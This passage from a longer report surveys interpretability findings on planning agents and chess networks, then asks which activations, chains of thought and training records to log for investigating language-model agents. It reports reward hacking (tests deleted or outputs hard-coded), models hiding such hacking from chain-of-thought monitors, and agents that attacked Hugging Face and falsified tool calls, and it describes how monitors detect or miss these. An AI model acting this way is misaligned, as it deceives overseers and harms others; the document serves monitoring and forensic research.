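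In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a different DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps, and found that much of its plan can be read from single channels without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and called 59 of them path channels. Of these, 20 show where the agent will push boxes, 10 show where it will walk, and 29 combine several directions. For example, a "box right" channel is active on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. Of the other 37 channels, 16 represent the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

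Many of the channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and in some, a negative activation means that the agent will make the move. An investigator whose log listed "layer 0, channel 14" without its shift and sign could put the planned push on the wrong square or miss it.

### How the plan grows

The weights between the path channels show how the network builds a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues call the important ones plan extension kernels. Each is a 3 × 3 filter that connects one channel to another, or to itself at the next tick. If "box right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, extending the path forwards from the box. Another kernel extends the path backwards from the target.

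Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and its target is on square 6. In an idealised version of the process, "box right" first becomes active on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, from which a push would reach the target. It spreads to squares 2 and 4 at the next update and to square 3 at the one after, which completes the path. The kernels that connect different directions are weaker, so the path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

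Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This cancels the last few planned moves and lets another route develop. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested several parts of this account. They erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute these channels from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels in this way reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. To test backtracking, the researchers made the negative activations at dead ends positive. This stopped the network from withdrawing the plan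 in 85% of cases when done in the long-range channels, but in only 49% when done in the short-range channels.

They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move, and measured how often it did so over 10,000 moves:

| Edited variables | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5% |
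| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for agent movement | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also pick up channels that accompany the plan without causing the move. The figures for agent movement support this, but the difference for box movement is within the margin of error. The high score in the first row is less informative than it looks, because those channels are the last step before the output. An investigator who recorded them would learn what the agent was about to do, which the action log already shows, but little about why.

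The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back. The account doesn't explain how the agent decides to switch, or why a small change to a seemingly irrelevant obstacle can change its route.

### Why the agent's memory belongs in the log

What a DRC agent does depends on its recurrent state as well as the board. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13, and wrote all but a few squares of each path into the network's recurrent state. The agent chose the longer path when both paths were missing two squares. On the same board, it chose the shorter path when the longer one was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two.

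The plan can also change while the board stays the same. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the moves that the probes read from the network increasingly matched the agent's later moves. A recorder that skipped frames in which the board didn't change would miss this.

Like the LSTM in the small Atari agent, each layer has two sets of recurrent numbers, its output and an internal store. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the internal store with its average at the start of every step, the network's performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the layers' output, the network solved no levels. A recorder should keep both, because 21% is a substantial loss and Bush and colleagues found the plan in their agent's internal store. If it can keep only one, it should keep the output, which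 is 9,600 numbers on a 10 × 10 board. It should also keep all 96 channels, because the 37 outside the plan still made some difference and the decision to switch boxes may depend on them.

An engineer would have needed early checkpoints to see the plan develop during training. The mutual suppression between directions was fully formed after 19 million of the 2 billion steps, less than 1% of the run. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million. They found that their agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time probes could decode its plan well.

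### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Even so, researchers could predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Many of these concepts became predictable at around the same time in training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. Recording how it learned chess would therefore have required closely spaced checkpoints during that period.

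These findings come largely from probes, so AlphaZero may not use all of these concepts. They also cover only concepts that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts without human labels. The search used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of the concepts it found, to test whether people could understand and apply them. A recorder that kept only the directions for familiar concepts such as king safety would have missed any new ones, so a recorder should keep whole layers.

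### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Stronger causal evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. In play, it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the studies below use only the network. This network was trained by supervised learning to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so it bears on reinforcement learning only indirectly. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Every layer has a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can look up what the network stores about a particular square.

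In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers its own future moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The player makes the first and third moves in each puzzle, and the opponent makes the second. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, it should store important information on the square where the third move lands.

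Each patch replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's square, patching the most influential remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also identify the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

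They then found a single attention head, the 12th in layer 12, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. For each position, the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. Setting only the weight that links those two squares in this head to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

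This head's importance depends on the type of puzzle, so putting it at the top of a list of variables to record would be a mistake. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which of the three moves land on the same square. The head matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the third move lands where the reply did, or all three squares differ, no single head stands out. Jenner and colleagues had selected hard puzzles, which raised the share in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83% and made the head look more generally important than it is.

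Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could read the seventh only poorly. He used puzzles from the same database and a version of the same network, so his results extend the original finding but don't show that other networks look ahead.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more serious problem with explaining behaviour from a few well-understood variables. They passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that layer. Using selection rules like Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network played a different one, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

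Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large influence, the same attention head still carried information back from it, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer. Someone who logged only the look-ahead variables would therefore have expected a move that the network didn't play.

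Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe moves. Most of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. They used another chess program's formulas for things like king safety and found that later layers increasingly favoured safer moves. When they altered layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

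That is good evidence that such a preference contributes, but the same change also let the network solve 34% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. The change seems to make the network more aggressive in general as well as undoing the override. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the preference works. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

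For this network, a recorder should have kept the late layers' activations on all 64 squares, or at least the move that each layer favoured. The network's value estimates were also a useful clue. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network played. An investigator could have checked this without recording the layers, by running the network on both positions.

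### What carries over to another agent

| | Maze agent | Sokoban agents | Leela network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers found the variables | Looking through 128 channels | Probes, then looking through 96 channels | Patching the squares of known future moves |
| What they could name in advance | The cheese's location | The planned moves for each square | The squares of future moves |
| What they could not | What decides between cheese and corner | Which channels hold the plan, and what makes the agent switch boxes | The late preference for safe moves |
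| Evidence from other networks | Similar behaviour in networks with other cheese regions | Similar channels and kernels in four more | Forgotten puzzles in several |

Knowing what to compare the activations with was harder than getting enough computing time. Jenner and colleagues' experiments took about a day in total on a fast processor, and Cruz's took two days on a single consumer graphics card. The maze and Sokoban researchers could compare a channel with a picture of the board, and the chess researchers had a large public database with the best moves already marked. A care robot has no such list of correct moves, so the same search would take much more work.

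The best evidence that findings carry over between networks comes from Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically by testing how well each predicted the agent's later moves. All four had short-range and long-range path channels and similar plan extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. Bush and colleagues' agent, which received symbols instead of coloured pixels, also seemed to plan from both ends, though the two papers share an author and so are not fully independent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

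Before training, the channels of a layer differ only in their random starting weights, so a second run could easily put "box right" in a different channel. A recorder configured to keep channel 17 would then store the wrong variable after retraining, without any error message. The automatic labels help, but they are imperfect. On the network that the researchers had labelled by hand, they identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 74%, where 100% would mean no missed channels and no false ones. The method also uses the agent's later actions, so an engineer can apply it only to channels that she has already recorded.

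## What should be recorded in language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers had to infer the plans of the Sokoban and chess networks from their activations. A language model often writes out a plan in words before it acts, and that text is much easier to store and read than activations. But the text may leave out part of what the network computed, and keeping every activation as a precaution would take tens of thousands of times as much space as the text.

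### Each token is an action

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one token, adds it to the text and repeats. In the learning loop, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the network is the policy. A grader scores the finished answer. For a program the grader may run tests, and for a conversation it is often a reward model.

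Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write the aim of this training as maximising the average of

R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the score, π the current policy, π_ref a fixed reference policy, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Some algorithms set β to zero. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, the policy starts out as an existing language model, and the penalty stops its language from drifting. The Atari agent started from random weights, but a language model already has most of its internal variables before the first reward arrives.

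The score usually applies to the whole answer. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a loss in which one advantage multiplies the log-probability of every token. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same problem. The two that pass the tests earn 1 each, and the other six earn 0. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average reward of 0.25. Before any rescaling, every token in a passing program then has an advantage of 0.75, and every token in a failing one has −0.25. If a passing program consists of 300 tokens of legitimate code and 10 that delete a test, all 310 have the same advantage. Logging the advantage of each token therefore adds no information beyond one score per answer. GRPO also has no value estimate to log.

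Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, studied Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, some of its candidate variables would take up:

| Variable | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text, including written reasoning and tool calls | about 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| Probability of the chosen token | 2 bytes | 2 MB |
| Residual stream after one layer | 8 KB | 8 GB |
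| Residual stream after every layer | 295 KB | 295 GB |

The last row still leaves out the attention weights and the units inside each layer. The grader's score takes almost no space to store, but if the grader is a network, it has internal variables too. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes training sparse autoencoders on a reward model's activations to find features that separate reward hacking from normal reasoning steps. A log of scores should at least include the version of the grader that produced them.

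### What the training changes in the weights

If reinforcement learning changed only a few layers, a developer could record just those. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Some of the seven algorithms, such as DPO, learn from stored comparisons between answers instead of from new attempts.

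Training only the small set of weights that changed seems to be enough to reproduce the effect of full training. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and let only those weights move, 94.0% and 90.5% of the final weights matched the originals, and the new models did at least as well on every test. The changes were spread almost evenly across the layers, except for the normalisation layers, which barely changed. Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because the model trains on text to which it already gives a high probability.

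Zhu and colleagues dispute this explanation. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, the values it can hold are 0.0078 apart, so a weight of 1.0 that training has raised by 0.003 is still stored as 1.0. Near 0.01 the gap is 0.00006, so the same change would show clearly in the stored value. A fixed tolerance, by contrast, can hide changes in tiny weights. A weight of 0.0005 can move by two of the format's steps, about 0.000008, and still count as unchanged.

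Zhu and colleagues compared weights before and after reinforcement learning using a test for exact equality, and found that 36% to 92% were unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each change larger, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared. They attribute the sparsity only partly to rounding, because the training software adds up updates at higher precision. They also argue that the structure of the original network steers the larger changes to the same places each time. They compared one layer across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. On average, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs had changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

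A developer can't tell from either explanation which layers to record. The regions that Zhu and colleagues identify are rows and columns within a layer's weights, not particular layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports a fairly even pattern across the middle layers, and finds that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning changes weights in a distinctive way. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it changes their structure in much the same way as supervised training does.

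Even a clear pattern in the weights could lead an investigator to record the wrong layer. Suppose layer 10 of the original model has a feature for "these tests can be edited", with an activation of 2. Reinforcement learning doesn't change layer 10, but it raises the weight that connects this feature to the decision to edit, in layer 25, from 0.1 to 0.5, so the feature's contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The investigator would want to record the feature's activation in layer 10, even though no weight changed there.

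Comparing activations is more direct, but results so far differ on which layers are most affected. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, GRPO reorganised the middle layers most, around layer 12. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether probes trained on a model before post-training still worked afterwards, and whether probes trained afterwards worked on the earlier model. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, probes on deeper layers lost more accuracy. New probes trained on each version could still find the information. Post-training includes supervised steps, so reinforcement learning may not be responsible. Still, a developer who uses a probe should store the model version it was trained on and test the probe again after every round of training.

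### Detecting reward hacking from activations

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the reward's designers did not intend, as the cleaning robot did when it tipped out its bin. A coding model can do this by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They used activations from both versions to train a sparse autoencoder for each monitored layer and a simple classifier that estimates at every token which version is writing. The monitor scores an answer by averaging these estimates over its tokens and the monitored layers.

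They then tested the monitor on versions they had not used to build it, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Its F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. This is encouraging, but these models learned to hack by copying examples, not by reinforcement learning. The classifier was also trained on labels for which version wrote an answer, not whether the answer cheated, so it may have partly learned other differences between the versions.

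In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Recording activations only for the last few tokens would miss much of what the monitor detected in Llama.

Jiang and colleagues labelled individual runs instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems, with up to three turns per run. The model could edit the tests in some runs but only its own program in others. GPT-5.4 checked most of the runs for shortcuts, such as weakening a test or hard-coding the expected output. The best activation-only monitor that needed no extra run of the model used the residual stream after layers 18 and 24. It scored every token in the final turn and averaged the eight highest scores.

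The table shows how often a monitor gave a shortcut a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. None of the test problems had appeared in training.

| Evidence | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from two layers | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Several activation monitors and the file features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

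With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the combined monitor caught 99% of the shortcuts. The file features alone did almost as well, and they did better than the activations when the model could edit the tests, because an edited test is visible in the file. Activations add more when the shortcut is less obvious from the final files. They are also available sooner, and the activation monitor already scored 0.917 halfway through the final turn.

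The labels made a bigger difference than the choice between files and activations. In the runs with editable tests, the activation monitor scored 0.981 at recognising shortcut attempts when Jiang and colleagues trained it on all attempts, but 0.650 when they trained it only on shortcuts that fooled the visible tests. A developer who keeps only the grader's scores can't make the better labels, because a failed attempt to cheat and an honest failure both score 0. The final files and the original tests need to be in the log too.

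These runs came from prompts that told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission, the model took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 runs with read-only tests. Without retraining, three versions of the activation monitor caught 73% to 86% of those 37 runs and flagged at most 0.3% of the honest runs. With editable tests, the model still took shortcuts often, in 593 of 3,040 runs. The monitors caught 76% to 84% of these and flagged 2.2% to 3.0% of the honest runs. This is a fair test of how the monitors handle a new prompt, but the model, the kind of task and the kinds of shortcut were unchanged.

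When cheating is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If one run in 10,000 cheats, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms for every real case. That is a burden if a person has to respond to each alarm, but it matters less if the score is used only to choose which runs' activations to keep in full, since a false alarm then only wastes disk space. The activation monitor adds about 3 milliseconds per turn, while generating a single token takes about 25.

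Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor during reinforcement learning by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Strong penalties reduced this share to 1% to 5%, while the weakest penalty made almost no difference after 120 training steps. A developer who trains this way should log the reward and the penalty separately, because different combinations can give the same total. With a penalty weight of 10, a passing answer with a monitor score of 0.1 has a total reward of 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, the same as a failing answer with a monitor score of 0.

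### Raw activations, features and words

The activation monitor in *HACKTRACE* did well without a sparse autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested more systematically whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes. It focused on conditions in which the features seemed likely to help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The robot-arm monitor described earlier gave a similar result.

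Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks, and the features may still help a person understand an alarm. But their result is another reason to store a layer's raw activations, since an engineer can compute features from them later, perhaps with a better autoencoder.

Detecting a hidden aim is harder than detecting an edited test, because there may be no list of examples to train on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026, describes a method that needs no labelled examples. It translates an activation into the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

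J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last layer at position t′. Multiplying an activation by J and then by the model's output weights gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Suppose that raising some direction in layer 20 by 1 adds 0.5 on average to the score for "reward". Ignoring a rescaling step, an activity of 4 in that direction then adds 2.

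In a model that the researchers had trained to appeal to the biases of reward models, the method brought up the words "reward" and "bias". In another model, which was disposed to write malicious code, it brought up "secretly" and "trick". The results are striking, but the researchers knew what each model had learned, and two cases are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Other developers have run a stricter test, blind audits of models with planted aims. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete.

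This work offers some guidance on which layers to record. In roughly the first third of the model the words were mostly noise, and in the last few layers they turned into predictions of the next token. The useful content was in the layers between, a range that also includes layers 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start if a developer can record only a few, although both results depend on a particular way of reading the activations.

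Investigators should also record activations at the prompt's positions, not only during the model's answer. After post-training, words for the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, appeared in the activations while the model was still processing the user's message. These activations could therefore show how the model had interpreted a request before it wrote anything.

### Written reasoning as a recorded variable

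Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before an answer or a tool call. It can be read without a probe, and recording it for Qwen3-8B would take about 4 bytes per token instead of 295 KB. It can also reveal a plan that the final answer would not show. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. The paper notes that public incident databases usually lack this text because it may be sensitive.

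A network can compute things it doesn't write down. Wilhelm and colleagues cite research finding that models may leave out relevant reasoning, and that only some of the written steps affect the answer. In the Transformer Circuits experiments, the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the middle layers when a model was being tested, even though its output didn't mention the test. A written step, like an activation, may also accompany an action without causing it. An engineer can check this by changing the step and seeing whether the action changes.

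How much the text reveals also varies between models. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. As an invented example, suppose each model misbehaves in 100 runs, and a reader of the reasoning can detect the misbehavior in 90 of Sol's runs but only 60 of Astra's. Astra's log would be less useful to an investigator than Sol's, even though the two logs would be the same size.

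OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could go undetected comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes the model's technical report, which states that OpenAI's standard evaluations also showed a decrease in monitorability. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely only on its chain of thought.

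What to record may also depend on the network's design. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped design, which sends activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that no readable reasoning remained. A recorder for a looped model would have to store the pass number along with the layer, just as it would have to store the tick for the Sokoban agents.

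Training can also make a model's chain of thought a less reliable record of its behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites evidence that penalising a model for writing about reward hacking can lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer should therefore log whether the grader saw the chain of thought and whether the text affected the reward. Without that information, an investigator can't tell whether a model whose reasoning doesn't mention reward hacking is well behaved or has learned in training to leave it out.

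### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators can study agents' behaviour from text alone, as they did after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources of evidence, neither of which includes activations: about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with their full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

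| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | Messages and transcripts | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they join? | Chains of thought and messages | Mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked |
| Did they recognise that it was out of scope? | Chains of thought | Yes, in the cases METR describes |
| When did each action happen? | Start and end times of each run | Approximate times, which the investigators had to reconstruct |
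| How did training produce the behaviour? | Outside the investigation's scope | Open |

The agents' written reasoning was especially useful for explaining their motives. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain why they went to so much trouble over this check.

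The two separate records also let the investigators estimate what was missing. They searched the transcripts for the actions that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all in small and obvious trials. Developers should therefore also log tool calls on the tool's side, where the agent can't alter them.

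Text at this scale was cheap to store but expensive to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol made errors that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. (Activations would have been far bulkier. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would need about 380 terabytes.)

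The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but they couldn't remove that reason from the text to see whether the agent would have joined anyway, or examine its activations for something the text left out.

The largest gap concerns training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that the misbehaviour might have arisen because the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. To test that idea, an investigator would need the transcripts and grader scores from that training, and checkpoints from before and after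 it.

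## Is it enough to store inputs and weights and recompute the rest later?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the agents' text but could not run most of the models that wrote it. With working copies, they could have recomputed activations that nobody had recorded. The same approach could work for any trained network. If the recorder stored every input and the developer kept the weights, an engineer could compute the other variables when needed, which seems to remove the need to choose which ones to record.

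### The argument and the storage sum

One step of an agent with a memory can be written as

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t; w)

where o_t is the observation at step t, h_{t−1} is the recurrent state from the step before, and w stands for the weights. Every activation at step t depends on the same three things. An engineer who has the weights, the starting state and all the observations can therefore run the network again and read off any layer at any step. The usual name for this is replay.

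Replay can also save space. For example, an agent like the one that looked for cheese in a maze might have a 64 × 64 colour image as input and a middle layer of 128 channels. The image takes one byte per colour value, and each activation takes four.

| Record | Calculation | Bytes per step | One hour at 10 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 0.44 GB |
| Eleven channels of the layer | 11 × 16 × 16 × 4 | 11,264 | 0.41 GB |
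| The whole layer | 128 × 16 × 16 × 4 | 131,072 | 4.7 GB |

Storing the eleven channels that researchers picked out by eye would take only 8% less space than storing the image. But with the image and one 14-megabyte copy of the weights, an engineer can recompute those eleven channels, the other 117, and every other layer. Storing inputs instead of activations saves far more space for a language model, because its text is so much smaller than its activations.

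For a robot with high-resolution cameras, inputs can take more space than the activations computed from them. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels takes 6.2 megabytes, while the activations of a late layer of 512 units take 2 kilobytes. Many networks shrink the image before using it, so the recorder should store the smaller version that the network actually received. It also shouldn't use compression that alters pixels, such as JPEG, unless the network received the altered image too.

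### Replaying a training run

*Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to training. Developers often discover which variables they should have logged only after a run has gone wrong, but logging everything in advance is slow. When Garcia and colleagues logged histograms of a small image classifier's activations, weights and gradients four times per epoch (one pass through the training data), training took 180% longer. Full activations would have taken more space, since histograms are only summaries.

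The tool flor saves checkpoints during training and recomputes other variables on request. A checkpoint includes the weights and the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. A separate process writes each checkpoint to disk while training continues. In tests on eight training jobs, checkpointing added an average of 1.74% to the training time. Writing the histograms in the same way cut their overhead from 180% to 26%.

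The developer sets a limit on the overhead, and flor spaces out the checkpoints to stay within it. If an epoch takes C seconds, a checkpoint takes M seconds, and the limit is ε, then after n epochs flor allows k checkpoints only if

k × M < ε × n × C

Suppose an epoch takes 100 seconds and a checkpoint takes 20. If overhead is limited to 6.67%, the value used in the experiments, flor can save about one checkpoint every three epochs. The rule made the most difference when fine-tuning large language models, because the checkpoints were huge and the epochs short. Without it, the overhead in two such jobs would have been 91% and 28%.

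How quickly a developer can recover a variable depends on where the program computes it. If the program can compute it at the end of each epoch, as with the network's output on a test image, Flor loads the checkpoints and skips the training between them, which was 7 to 1,123 times faster than repeating the whole run. Activations during training take longer to recover, because the program computes them in the middle of an epoch and no checkpoint contains them. To recover them for every epoch, Flor has to repeat all the training, and can save time only by starting several machines from different checkpoints. With 200 epochs and 16 processors, at least one processor must handle 13 epochs, so the best possible speed-up is 200/13, or about 15 times. The measured speed-up was close to that. A developer who needs only a few epochs can repeat just those.

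Flor analyses the program's code to determine what to save, so it can also miss something that a checkpoint should contain. It therefore compares the loss and accuracy logged during the replay with the original values and warns the developer if they differ. Any replay needs a similar check, because the activations from a faulty replay look as plausible as the correct ones.

All eight jobs were supervised, which means that the training data sat in a file and the developer could simply read them again. In reinforcement learning, the agent generates the data by acting. To repeat a stretch of training, an engineer needs either a simulator that behaves identically the second time or a recording of the observations, actions and rewards. The recording is safer, and it is the only option for a robot trained in the real world. For the small Atari agent and the 10-million-step run described earlier,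 the storage would be:

| Record | Storage |
|---|---|
| Every frame, at one byte per pixel | 64 GB |
| The weights after every round of updates | 43 GB |
| The recurrent state of all eight copies at the start of every round | 0.16 GB |
| Every activation | 2,740 GB |

The first three rows add up to about 4% of the fourth. Storing the data in those three rows also lets the engineer see what the network computed as it played without repeating any training, because she can load the weights for the round she wants and run the recorded frames through them. If she had saved only every hundredth checkpoint, she would need to repeat up to 99 rounds of updates with the same rewards, optimiser state and order of samples. With an algorithm like A3C, she would also need the order in which the agents' updates reached the server.

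### Gaps in the record

The recurrent state is easy to leave out of the log, and the effect of omitting it depends on how long the network retains information. Suppose an agent's memory is a single number, h_t = 0.9h_{t−1} + o_t. The log starts when the true value is 5, but the engineer replaying it assumes 0. Her error shrinks by 10% at each step, to 1.74 after 10 steps and 0.03 after 50. If the agent instead keeps a running count, h_t = h_{t−1} + o_t, her error stays at 5. A trained recurrent layer may contain both kinds of memory, so she can't rely on the error fading. In Sokoban, researchers changed an agent's route by writing a plan into its recurrent state, and a replay from the wrong state could similarly show a plan that the agent never had.

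Saving the state at intervals solves this problem and takes little storage. The small Atari agent's state takes 2 kilobytes. If a recorder saves it once a minute and the agent takes 10 steps per second, the engineer never has to replay more than 600 steps to reach a given moment.

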